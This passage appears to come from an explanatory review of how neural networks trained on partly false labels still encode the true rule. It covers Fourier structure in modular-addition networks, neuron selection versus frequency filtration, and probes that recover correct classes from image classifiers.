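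A neuron's strength can overstate its contribution. If the largest entries of u and v are negative, ReLU sets their sum to zero, so the neuron may never contribute as much as the formula predicts.

More seriously, neither score reveals memorised material inside a periodic neuron. The mixed neuron has nearly the same IPR as a pure wave and the highest strength of the three. The problem gets worse as P grows. Suppose w is a wave of height 1 with P = 113, and memorisation adds a spike of height 2 where the wave is zero. The IPR only drops from 0.50 to about 0.44, although the memorised weight is twice as large as any weight in the rule's wave.

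### Selecting a subnetwork

Liu and Lu's selection procedure works with either score:

1. Score all the neurons and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Keep only the top neuron, then the top two, and so on up to the whole network. Measure accuracy on the validation set each time.
3. Choose the number of neurons with the highest validation accuracy. These neurons are the generalising subnetwork.
4. Start again from the bottom of the ranking, adding neurons until the group reproduces a chosen share of the false labels. This is the memorising subnetwork.

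Selection needs no theory of the task, but it needs correct answers to choose how many neurons to keep, which is all it uses them for. The validation set has about 2,550 correct answers, twice as many as the training set has at 80% noise. Filtration uses none.

Selecting neurons improved accuracy on unseen sums, especially when few of the training labels were false. Selecting by strength worked about as well as selecting by IPR. When more labels were false, fewer neurons had high scores and the generalising subnetwork was smaller.

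On multiplication, selecting neurons by strength improved the results significantly, but selecting by IPR didn't noticeably help, probably because a wave over the exponents has a low IPR when the numbers are in their usual order. Strength is the same in any order because it uses only the largest entry of each list. IPR would probably work on multiplication too if one listed the numbers by exponent.

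All these gains were small compared with those from filtration. Filtering the selected subnetwork improved it further, but recovered less of the rule than filtering the whole network.

In sufficiently wide networks, the generalising and memorising subnetworks had no neurons in common. This is much weaker evidence of a clean division than Doshi and colleagues' result. It shows only that one group of neurons is enough to reach the best accuracy available by selection, and that a separate group is enough to reproduce the false labels. Both groups may still contain a mix of memorised material and parts of the rule.

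### Spread across neurons and mixing inside them

A toy network shows how selection can help but still work much less well than filtration. It has three neurons and five possible answers, 0 to 4, of which 1 is correct.

| Neuron | Contribution from the rule | Contribution from memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 4, 6, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 4, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 14, 0 |

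Cleaning a neuron means removing its memorised contribution. The next table shows how far the correct answer is ahead of the best wrong one.

| Neurons kept | Total scores | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7, 12, 6, 14, 6 | −2 |
| A and B | 7, 8, 6, 0, 0 | 1 |
| A and B, cleaned | 6, 8, 6, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All three, cleaned | 6, 12, 6, 0, 6 | 6 |

No other selection of uncleaned neurons gets the right answer. Neuron C has to be excluded because of its memorised label, but excluding it also removes a third of the rule's support for answer 1. Once cleaned, C is as useful as the others.

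The four results rank in the same order as Liu and Lu's. Filtering their whole network recovered more of the rule than filtering only the selected neurons, so the discarded neurons must have held usable parts of it. This is the evidence that the rule is spread across neurons. Filtering also improved recovery from the selected neurons, so they must have contained something that interfered with the rule, which is the evidence for mixing inside neurons.

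Filtration also improved networks trained without any false labels, so the interfering material need not be memorised labels. One could check this by counting how many false labels the selected neurons reproduce before and after filtration.

The evidence that the rule is spread across many neurons has a different weakness. The selected subnetwork is smaller, so it could do badly just because it has too few neurons for the unwanted terms to cancel, whichever neurons they are. Swaroop's untrained networks, built from ideal waves for addition modulo 97, got 36.5% of sums right with 64 ReLU neurons, 74.8% with 128 and 97.9% with 256. In that case, the rule would still be spread out, in the sense that it needs hundreds of neurons, but the neurons might be largely interchangeable.

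Comparing the selected neurons with an equal number chosen at random, with both sets filtered, would help settle this. If the random neurons did as well, we would learn little from the ranking about which neurons hold the rule.

Liu and Lu also chose the size of the subnetwork by its accuracy before filtering. The best size after filtering is probably larger, because a neuron that lowers accuracy before filtering can raise it afterward. Choosing the size after filtering would be fairer to the combined method. The best subnetwork might then include every neuron, which would be good evidence that the rule is spread across many neurons.

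### Could a better selection close the gap?

Selection may have done badly partly because the scores are poor. Neither IPR nor strength checks the phases, so a neuron with three perfect waves but the wrong phases would get the highest possible IPR and contribute nothing useful to the rule. The two scores gave similar results, but this is only weak evidence that they are sound, because they mostly pick the same neurons.

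Periodicity also develops in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra found that the IPR rises during training in such networks, including some trained on random labels. A neuron with a low score can still be useful. No ReLU neuron counted as periodic in the networks from which Swaroop extracted an addition rule just after memorisation, so selecting neurons by periodicity would have discarded them all.

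Liu and Lu's procedure also tests very few of the possible subsets: 1,025 out of more than 10³⁰⁸ in a network of 1,025 neurons. It scores each neuron separately, but a neuron's value depends on which others remain, because unwanted terms have to cancel between neurons. A search that scored whole groups might find a subset with a better balance of frequencies and phases.

A wider search would have so many subsets to choose from that, by fitting the validation answers, it could assemble a working rule from neurons that had never learned one. It would need the same control as filtration, a run on networks with random weights. It would also still have to keep or drop each neuron as a whole, so it could not remove a false label from a neuron that the rule needs. How much this matters depends on how mixed the neurons are, which probably varies with the training conditions.

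### Differences between the two studies

Doshi and colleagues' pruning experiment and Liu and Lu's default setting differ in almost every respect.

| | Doshi and colleagues | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 97 | 113 |
| Neurons | 500 | 17 to 4,097 |
| Activation function | Squaring | ReLU |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| False labels | 35% | Up to 80% |

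(Cross-entropy penalises a network for giving the label a low probability, while squared error penalises the distance between its scores and the ideal ones.)

The two studies also measured success differently. Doshi and colleagues' network already got nearly all unseen sums right before they deleted any neurons, so there was almost nothing to recover. Deletion succeeded because it removed the memorised false labels without harming the rule. Liu and Lu tried to recover a rule from networks that, at high noise, got many unseen sums wrong. The results are therefore compatible. The high-IPR neurons in the earlier study may also have contained some memorised material, provided it was too weak to change the highest-scoring answer.

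Swaroop's experiments come closest to connecting the two, since they used ReLU and cross-entropy with up to 30% false labels. Networks trained on true labels again had two clear groups of neurons, and deleting the irregular ones changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. As the noise ratio rose, neurons with intermediate scores filled the space between the groups until there was no clear boundary. The remaining periodic neurons still had the right phases at every noise level, but there were fewer of them. Label noise therefore makes the two groups hard to tell apart in the case where one would most want to separate them.

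Wang and colleagues found that true examples drive the growth of the most periodic neurons, which also suggests a division between neurons. Only 10% of the labels in their networks' training data were false, so mixing may increase with the share of false labels.

But noise cannot be the whole explanation. Swaroop's networks got just 5.2% of unseen sums right at 20% noise, while Doshi and colleagues' got nearly all of them right at 35%. Swaroop trained on 30% of the table instead of half, which must have made the task harder. The loss and the activation function probably also matter. Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy were more sensitive to false labels. ReLU networks with 500 neurons needed more regularisation to generalise, though those with 5,000 did far better. The pruning they report was on networks with a squaring activation trained with squared error,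 so it is not known whether pruning would have worked as well on the ReLU or cross-entropy networks.

Squaring does not guarantee a clean division either. Liu and Lu's squaring networks also improved with filtration, so their weights contained material that interfered with the rule. Neither study ran the obvious experiment, which is to start from Doshi and colleagues' network, change the noise ratio, the loss and the activation function one at a time, and repeat the pruning after each change.

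### Knowing the pattern or editing the neuron

On addition, selecting neurons by IPR did no better than selecting them by strength, although only selection by IPR uses the knowledge that the rule consists of waves. That knowledge made a large difference only when Liu and Lu used it to change the weights inside each neuron. These results cast doubt on their suggestion that extracting knowledge from a trained network may require prior knowledge of the task's structure, which they made because selection without such knowledge fell short of filtration.

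| | Keeps or deletes whole neurons | Changes what each neuron computes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses knowledge of waves | Selection by IPR: limited gain | Filtration: near-perfect accuracy |
| Does not use it | Selection by strength: similar gain | Activation swap: accuracy steady or higher |

The advantage of filtration could therefore come mostly from working inside the neurons. The activation swap described earlier is weak evidence for this, since it changes every neuron's response without any choice of frequency. But the swap is crude because it relies on the rule's symmetry. A stronger test would be a method that edits each neuron's weights but uses no information about waves. If it worked nearly as well as filtration, a general extraction tool would look much more feasible than Liu and Lu suggest.

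## The mathematics of a rule that no single neuron holds

Liu and Lu inferred from experiments that many neurons share the addition rule. School trigonometry explains why for networks whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds one useful signal and eight unwanted ones to the scores, and the unwanted signals cancel only across a group of neurons with different phases.

A single neuron also fails for a simpler reason, which is that it ranks the answers in the same order for every sum. Its activation is one number, zero or positive, that multiplies the whole outgoing list w, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. A one-neuron network without the constant list μ would therefore give the same answer every time, which is correct for one in every P sums, or less than 1% of the table when P = 113.

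### Nine waves from one neuron

Take a neuron from the exact solution behind frequency filtration, in which all three lists are waves with the same frequency ω. To keep the formulas short, let the waves have height 1, and write θ for 2πω/P, the angle that corresponds to one step on the clock:

u[a] = cos(θa + φₐ)

v[b] = cos(θb + φ_b)

w[c] = cos(θc + φₐ + φ_b)

The neuron adds (u[a] + v[b])² · w[c] to the score of answer c. The identity 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) turns the square into a constant and four waves:

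(u[a] + v[b])² = 1 + cos(θ(a + b) + φₐ + φ_b) + cos(θ(a − b) + φₐ − φ_b) + ½ cos(2θa + 2φₐ) + ½ cos(2θb + 2φ_b)

Multiplying by w[c] and applying the identity again gives nine waves. Each row of the table stands for the size times the cosine of the sum of the angle and the phases.

| Size | Angle | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | θ(a + b − c) | none |
| ½ | θ(a + b + c) | 2φₐ + 2φ_b |
| 1 | θc | φₐ + φ_b |
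| ½ | θ(a − b + c) | 2φₐ |
| ½ | θ(a − b − c) | −2φ_b |
| ¼ | θ(2a − c) | φₐ − φ_b |
| ¼ | θ(2b − c) | φ_b − φₐ |
| ¼ | θ(2a + c) | 3φₐ + φ_b |
| ¼ | θ(2b + c) | φₐ + 3φ_b |

Only the wave in a + b − c is useful. It is largest when c equals a + b on the clock, whatever the neuron's phases are, because the outgoing phase is the sum of the two incoming phases and cancels them. Liu and Lu's trained networks showed this alignment. If the outgoing phase were unrelated to the incoming ones, a leftover phase would remain in this wave. The other eight waves depend on the neuron's phases and can raise or lower the score of any answer. One of them is twice as large as the useful wave.

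### Summing over phases and frequencies

When we add up several neurons that have the same frequency but different phases, the useful wave grows with every neuron because it is identical in all of them. The unwanted waves start at different points, so they partly cancel.

Nine neurons are enough to cancel the unwanted waves completely. Each neuron has a different pair of phases φₐ and φ_b, with each phase set to 0, 120 or 240 degrees. Three equal waves that start a third of a turn apart add up to zero everywhere. In each unwanted wave, at least one of the two phases is multiplied by 1 or 2 (ignoring signs). This keeps that phase's three values a third of a turn apart, so summing over them removes the wave. Together, the nine neurons give 4.5 cos(θ(a + b − c)).

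One frequency still separates the answers badly when P is large. For P = 113 and ω = 1, the correct answer gets 4.5 and its neighbours on the clock get 4.493. Other frequencies also peak at the correct answer, but their remaining high points fall in different places. If z is the distance between c and a + b, then summing cos(2πωz/P) over all the frequencies from 1 to (P − 1)/2 gives

- (P − 1)/2, if z = 0
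- −½, for every other z

With nine neurons at each of the 56 frequencies, the correct answer gets 252 and every wrong answer gets −2.25.

For P = 5 there are only two frequencies, so 18 neurons complete the network. The table shows their scores for 2 + 4, whose answer is 1.

| Neurons | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, frequency 1, both phases 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
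| All nine, frequency 1 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 1.39 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| All nine, frequency 2 | −3.64 | 4.50 | −3.64 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| All 18 | −2.25 | 9.00 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

Each of the nine neurons at frequency 1 gives its highest score to answer 0, 2 or 3, but the sum of their outgoing lists peaks at answer 1. In the terms of the earlier toy examples, each neuron holds part of the rule rather than a copy of it.

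Deleting the neuron that contributes most at frequency 1 (phases 0 and 240) changes that group's scores for answers 0 and 1 to 2.99 and 2.36, so the group alone would answer 0. The whole network still answers 1, by 6.86 to 0.87, because the second frequency compensates.

### The flawed indicator

He and colleagues found trained networks that work almost exactly like this. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on the complete, correct table for P = 23, using the same incoming weights for both numbers. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and its outgoing phase was twice its incoming phase, as the alignment requires when φₐ and φ_b are equal. All 11 frequencies occurred. Within each frequency, the phases were nearly evenly spread around the circle, a property they call phase symmetry. The waves also had similar heights, so no neuron dominated the output.

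The sum over neurons has been described as a majority vote. The name is slightly misleading, since the winning answer need not be the top choice of most neurons, or even of any neuron in a group.

Sharing the incoming weights creates false peaks in the network's output. When φₐ = φ_b, the phases φₐ − φ_b and φ_b − φₐ are both zero, so the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c no longer depend on the neuron, and averaging across neurons cannot cancel them. They add peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. An indicator function is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so He and colleagues call the network's output a flawed indicator because of these peaks.

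For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the false peaks are at 4 (twice 2) and 3 (twice 4 is 8, which is 3 modulo 5). Three neurons per frequency, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, are now enough to cancel the waves that can be cancelled. The six neurons give the answers 0 to 4 scores of −1.50, 2.25, −1.50, 0.38 and 0.38. The correct answer, 1, still has the highest score, and training can make the false peaks harmless by enlarging all the scores. When the two numbers being added are equal, all the peaks coincide at the correct answer.

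Liu and Lu mostly used networks with separate incoming weights. In these networks, the false peaks also cancel, provided the difference between the two phases varies evenly across neurons, and the correct answer leads by twice as much per neuron.

To test how much the even spread matters, He and colleagues built networks of 128 ideal neurons and restricted either the frequencies or the phases. With evenly spread phases, the average loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 for four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. A subnetwork of perfectly periodic neurons can therefore be useless if their phases are too similar.

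Like Liu and Lu, He and colleagues swapped the activation function after training, but they tried more alternatives. The network still got every sum right when the absolute value, the square or the fourth power replaced ReLU. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level. Those two functions only change sign when their input does, so they lack the symmetric part that the rule relies on.

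### Competition inside a neuron

A freshly initialised neuron contains every frequency, since its weights are random. He and colleagues explain how one frequency takes over. They use squared activations, shared incoming weights, the complete table and very small starting weights. For one frequency in one neuron, let α and β be the heights of the incoming and outgoing waves, and let D be the misalignment, meaning twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. Early in training, these change at approximately the following rates:

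dα/dt = 2P αβ cos D

dβ/dt = P α² cos D

dD/dt = −P (4β + α²/β) sin D

The last equation drives D towards zero, so the phases line up. As they do, cos D approaches 1 and both heights grow faster. Larger heights speed up both the growth and the alignment, so a frequency that starts out a little taller or better aligned outgrows the rest. If all frequencies start at the same height, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

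At this stage the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so the equations for training one neuron don't depend on what the others have learned. In a wide network, the neurons still cover the frequencies and phases fairly evenly because they start from independent random weights. He et al. prove that the phases end up uniformly spread in the limit of infinitely many neurons. In a narrow network, or a small selected subnetwork, the coverage is less even and the cancellation is worse.

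They also trained a network on 75% of the table, with all labels true, and it grokked. When the network had just fitted its training set, one frequency had begun to stand out in each neuron, but weaker ones remained and the network failed on sums that were really new to it. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and test accuracy rose. This supports Liu and Lu's guess that the strongest wave carries the rule and the rest of the weights mostly serve memorisation, although the memorised labels here were true.

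### Why waves beat a lookup table

A network can fit the whole addition table without any waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct such a network from 2P² squaring neurons, two for each entry in the table. Each pair responds only to its own entry and adds 1 to the score of that entry's label. This works for any labels, correct or not, so something other than fitting the examples must favour waves. Morwani and colleagues argue that it is the margin.

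The margin is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong answer, measured on the example where this lead is smallest. Since larger weights give larger leads, one has to compare networks whose weights have the same total size. For squaring neurons, Morwani and colleagues measure this by taking the root of each neuron's summed squared weights, cubing it, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. Their theorem covers networks with at least 4(P − 1) neurons, for any prime P above 2. In every such network that has the largest possible margin on the complete, correct table,

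- each active neuron consists of three waves with the same frequency, equal heights and aligned phases
- every frequency from 1 to (P − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron

For P = 113, the width condition is 448 neurons. There are 56 frequencies, so at least 56 neurons must carry the rule, however large any single neuron is. This is about as close as the mathematics comes to showing that the rule must be distributed.

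The reason for the first property is a product. Averaged over all sums and all wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the lead is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where the hats denote Fourier coefficients and j runs over the nonzero frequencies. A frequency counts only if it is present in all three lists, and its contribution is the product of its three strengths. Suppose each list has strength 1 at one frequency. The product is 1. If each list divides its squared strength equally between two frequencies, it has about 0.71 at each, and the total is 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. Specialising is therefore worth more than spreading within a neuron.

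Across neurons, the opposite is true. The correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer is largest when all the wrong answers are tied, as in the last row of the 18-neuron example. They tie only when the network uses every frequency with equal weight.

By the same measure of size, the wave solution has about 7.6 times the lookup table's margin for P = 113. But the lookup table shrinks when it has fewer examples to store, while the wave solution stays the same size, and the two are equal at about 1,700 examples. At 80% noise, Liu and Lu's training set has only about 1,280 correctly labelled examples, so the margin argument alone gives little reason to expect waves there. This comparison is crude, since their networks used ReLU and a real network could store examples more efficiently than this table does. Still, the theorem assumes that the training set contains every sum with its true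 answer, and it does not explain why a network would find the rule among mostly false labels.

Whether a rule spreads across neurons also depends on how the size of the weights is measured. Doubling a squaring neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so a measure based on cubes favors neither one large neuron nor several small ones with the same total output. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so it penalizes the single large neuron less and discourages spreading. For ReLU neurons, doubling the weights multiplies the output by four, so ordinary weight decay favors neither.

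The theorem describes the best possible network but does not prove that training reaches it. Morwani and colleagues tested whether it does, using networks with 500 neurons and P = 71. In squaring networks trained with their measure as the penalty, almost all of the strength in each neuron's incoming weights was in one frequency. In ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty, around 90% of it was. Both kinds of network used all the frequencies about equally often.

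### Computing the right coordinates from the data

The analyses by Morwani and colleagues and by He and colleagues both begin with the weights written as waves, because earlier experiments had found waves in trained networks. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the shifts described earlier, which they express as statistics of the training data called probability signatures. One of these statistics records, for a given first number a, how often each second number b occurs with each answer c. For the complete addition table, it is a P × P grid with 1/P wherever c = a + b and 0 elsewhere.

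Multiplying a list by this grid shifts the list by *a* places and scales it by 1/*P*. An eigenvector of a grid is a list that the grid only multiplies by a number. For *P* = 4, one example is the list 1, i, −1, −i, where i² = −1. A shift by one place turns it into −i, 1, i, −1, which is the original list multiplied by −i. The grids for all values of *a* have the same eigenvectors, which are the waves of the discrete Fourier transform.

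The signatures also appear in the equations for how the weights change during training. When the weights are small and the data are balanced, the leading term in the equation for u combines v and w through these grids. Rewriting the lists in terms of the shared eigenvectors separates the frequencies. The strength of each frequency in u then grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in v and w, minus a loss from weight decay, and the same holds for the other two lists. The same product appears in Morwani and colleagues' margin. Removing weight decay and setting u equal to v gives He and colleagues' equations.

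Weight decay adds a threshold, because a frequency must start growing rapidly before decay shrinks it. Whether it does depends on the neuron's starting weights. If no frequency passes the threshold, all of the neuron's weights shrink toward zero.

The approximation predicts actual training fairly well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between the approximate and actual directions of weight change was around 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. In a small test with P = 7 and 50 GELU neurons, about half of the neurons developed a main frequency, and the prediction was correct for 93% of those. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would have been right about a third of the time.

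Wang and colleagues also analyse incomplete and partly false training sets, which the other proofs do not cover. With noise ratio α, the expected pull towards the waves shrinks to (1 − α) times its full strength, and the random labels add an error that averages to zero. At 80% noise, a fifth of the pull remains, still towards the correct rule. This result is the best available explanation of why Liu and Lu's networks could learn addition from mostly false answers, but it covers only the early stage of training, and the error grows as the true examples become fewer.

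This approach is attractive for extraction because nobody would have to guess the form of the rule, just as Wang and colleagues did not have to guess the Hadamard patterns for XOR. One would compute the signatures, find their shared eigenvectors and filter each neuron in those coordinates.

So far, Wang and colleagues have computed the coordinates only from complete tables of true answers, and anyone who has such a table doesn't need to extract the rule. The method would be useful for a noisy training set like Liu and Lu's, which at 80% noise has about 56 examples for each first number, about 11 of them true. The grids computed from that set would be mostly noise and would not share exact eigenvectors, so the method would have to find patterns that nearly fit all 113 grids. Wang and colleagues do not try this. If it worked, the network's contribution would be unclear, because a method that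 finds the rule's coordinates in noisy data might be able to recover the rule without the network.

### ReLU and other operations

Most of these proofs assume squared activations, or at least smooth ones, and those about training also assume small starting weights. The cancellation still occurs with ReLU. Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron with two independent random phases and the correct outgoing phase contributes, on average, (4/3π²) cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is about 0.135 times the useful wave. The other terms average to zero, as they do for squaring neurons. Swaroop proves that networks of ideal ReLU neurons, built from smooth or square waves, approach perfect accuracy as their width goes to infinity.

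These guarantees require far more neurons than the networks need in practice. Wang and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong answer to a given sum by 2P · exp(−DΔ²/72), where D is the number of neurons and Δ is the smallest average lead. For P = 113, if the neurons may all have the same frequency, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until D reaches about nine billion. Spreading the neurons evenly over all the frequencies lowers this to about 21,000. Swaroop's constructed networks were almost perfect with 512.

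The evidence on whether training leads ReLU neurons to single waves is mostly experimental. He and colleagues calculated that if a ReLU neuron starts with one frequency, each training step also pushes it slightly towards multiples of that frequency. The push towards r times the frequency falls off roughly as 1/r². The wave is therefore never quite pure, which fits the overtones that Swaroop found.

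A ReLU neuron can also fail to specialise. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied one neuron trained on the complete table without weight decay, for primes P of at least 5. Depending on its starting weights, the neuron can become permanently inactive, or stay active for a single entry of the table and memorise it. In both constructions, its weights can end up with equal strength in every frequency. Random starting weights lead to such outcomes with a probability above zero, so a single frequency cannot be guaranteed for every ReLU neuron. This probability is likely tiny for large P, because the constructions start from a neuron that responds to only one of the P² sums. The result also concerns a neuron trained alone, whereas a wide network can lose some of its neurons and still work.

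*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from addition to every finite group. A group is a set with an operation that, like addition on a clock, can always be undone. The shuffles of a deck of cards form a group in which the order of operations matters. The counterparts of waves are the group's irreducible representations, which can be matrices instead of single numbers. With squared activations, separate incoming weights and the complete table, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation, up to mirror images like those of a wave. Every task in this family has an exact symmetry, which the proofs use to separate the patterns. An image classifier has no such table, and the proofs don't identify the coordinates in which its neurons would separate.

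## Reading correct labels out of image classifiers that memorised wrong ones

Nobody can write down the rule that separates a handwritten 3 from an 8, so we can't search an image classifier's weights for a known pattern, the way we can look for waves in a network that does modular addition. We can instead use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, in this case the class of an image, from the activity of the network's neurons. If a probe classifies new images better than the network does, the activity contains information that the network's output doesn't use well.

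Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted probes to networks that had memorised false labels. Such networks do badly on new images. This could be because memorisation scrambled every layer, or because some layers still separate the true classes but the output makes poor use of them. The probes usually did better than the networks, often by a wide margin, which Ketha and Ramaswamy take as evidence for the second explanation. But probes also do well on untrained networks, so part of their accuracy comes from the probe itself and the images.

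### The minimum-angle probe

Ketha and Ramaswamy's main probe works on one layer at a time:

1. Feed the network all the training images with a given label and record the layer's activity. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, each image becomes a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions.
2. Add the negative of every point, which centres the cloud of points on the origin.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. Together they form the label's subspace.
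4. Do the same for every other label.
5. For a new image, measure the angle between its activity and the nearest point of each subspace. The label with the smallest angle is the answer.

Step 1 uses the same labels the network trained on, some of which are false, so the probe gets no extra information about the true classes.

In a layer with two neurons, two images labelled 1 might produce the activities (3, 1) and (6, 2), and two images labelled 7 might produce (1, 2) and (2, 4). Each pair lies on a line through the origin, at 18.4 degrees from the first neuron's axis for label 1 and 63.4 degrees for label 7. If a new image produces (1, 1), its angle is 45 degrees, which is 26.6 degrees from the first line and 18.4 from the second, so the probe labels the image 7.

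Now suppose a third image is labelled 1 but shows a 7, and produces (1, 2). The strongest direction for label 1 turns from 18.4 to 21.3 degrees. The new image is still closer to the line for 7, so one false label in three doesn't change the result here.

That is only true if the probe keeps a single direction. The strongest direction now accounts for 95.7% of the variance, so a probe that must capture 99% would also keep the second. The subspace for label 1 would then fill the whole plane, and every new image would make an angle of zero with it. Real layers have far more dimensions, but Ketha and Ramaswamy found that a single direction per label often worked better than the 99% threshold.

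In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) showed that choosing the smallest angle is the same as choosing the label with the highest score

Σᵢ (x · pᵢ)²

where x is the new image's activity and the pᵢ are the label's directions, each of length 1. In the original example, the scores are 1.6 for label 1 and 1.8 for label 7. The squares make this a quadratic probe, which can use combinations of neurons that a linear output layer could not.

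### Relative and absolute gains

Ketha and Ramaswamy describe noise by a corruption degree, the probability with which they redrew each training label from among all the classes. A redraw sometimes returns the true label, so with ten classes, a corruption degree of 80% gives a noise ratio of 72%.

They trained several kinds of network without the usual safeguards against memorisation, until training accuracy reached at least 99% or 500 epochs had passed. The MNIST network had four hidden layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 neurons. The others were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The table gives test accuracy at 80% corruption for five of the eight combinations of network and dataset, averaged over three runs. The last column shows results for probes they built from the true training labels.

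| Network and images | Network | Probe, noisy labels | Relative gain | Probe, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 160% | 95.8% |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 25.6% | 73.9% | 189% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 119% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.4% | 5.0% | 45% | 15.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 14% | 2.3% |

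(Their text gives 34% instead of 32.1% for the MNIST network.)

The relative gains make the results look more uniform than they are. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the probe turns a poor classifier into a fairly good one. On CIFAR-100, a relative gain of 45% is an increase of 1.5 percentage points, and the probe is still wrong on 95% of the images.

The probe on the best layer beat the network at every corruption degree from 20% to 80%, except for ResNet-18 at 20%, where it scored 0.28 points below the network's 67.4%. All these figures slightly favour the probe, because Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the best layer by its accuracy on the test images.

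Early in training, the MNIST network itself had reached more than 90% accuracy on the test images, even at 80% corruption, so stopping at the right moment would have given better results than using the probe later. In most of the follow-up's networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's rise together over the first few epochs, and then the network's falls much further. Much of what the probe finds at the end of training is left over from an ability that the network's own outputs showed earlier.

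The result does not depend on using angles. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, and nearest class mean, which compares a new image's activity with the average activity for each label. All five did about as well overall, and no method was consistently best, though they often did best in different layers.

### The objection that a probe learns the task itself

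Several years earlier, language model researchers had found that a probe's accuracy can show little about what the network has learned. If a layer's activity still identifies the input, a flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself.

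Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Training a language model doesn't teach it these tags, so the probe must memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
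|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracy on the real task hardly differs, but the largest probe could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it could predict real ones. Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained version. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Those scores alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, so the probe on ELMo apparently relied less on recognising individual words.

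Critics mostly accepted that probes need controls but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to control accuracy. The network's activity may make words easy to identify, which would help with random tags too. The paper's prompting method scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

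Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the information. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features. Researchers still use control labels, and now adapt them to the particular shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among states at the same position to test whether probes on a language model's reasoning were only detecting how far along the chain each state was. All 50 probes did better with the real labels.

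### What averaging can do without a trained network

Ketha and Ramaswamy's noisy-label probes are also open to this objection, even though most of the labels they get are false. Averaging over many examples removes random label noise, whether or not the network has learned anything.

Write m_c for the average activity of all images that truly belong to class c, and m̄ for the average over all images. If the classes are equally common and the corruption degree is p, the images that carry the label c have an average activity of about

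(1 − p) m_c + p m̄

A simple linear probe scores each label by taking the dot product of this average and the new image's activity. The term p m̄ adds the same amount to every label's score, so the ranking is the same as with true labels. Even at 80% corruption, the probe needs only enough images for random differences between them to average out, and MNIST has about 6,000 per label. For a large enough sample, the formula is exact only when a training image's activity doesn't depend on its false label, as in an untrained network. Training makes the formula less accurate because the network learns to respond to each training image according to the label it was given.

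This may also be why logistic regression does worse than the other linear probe in the follow-up. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to reproduce the training labels, including the false ones, and its accuracy on new images tends to fall along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy offer the same explanation as speculation.

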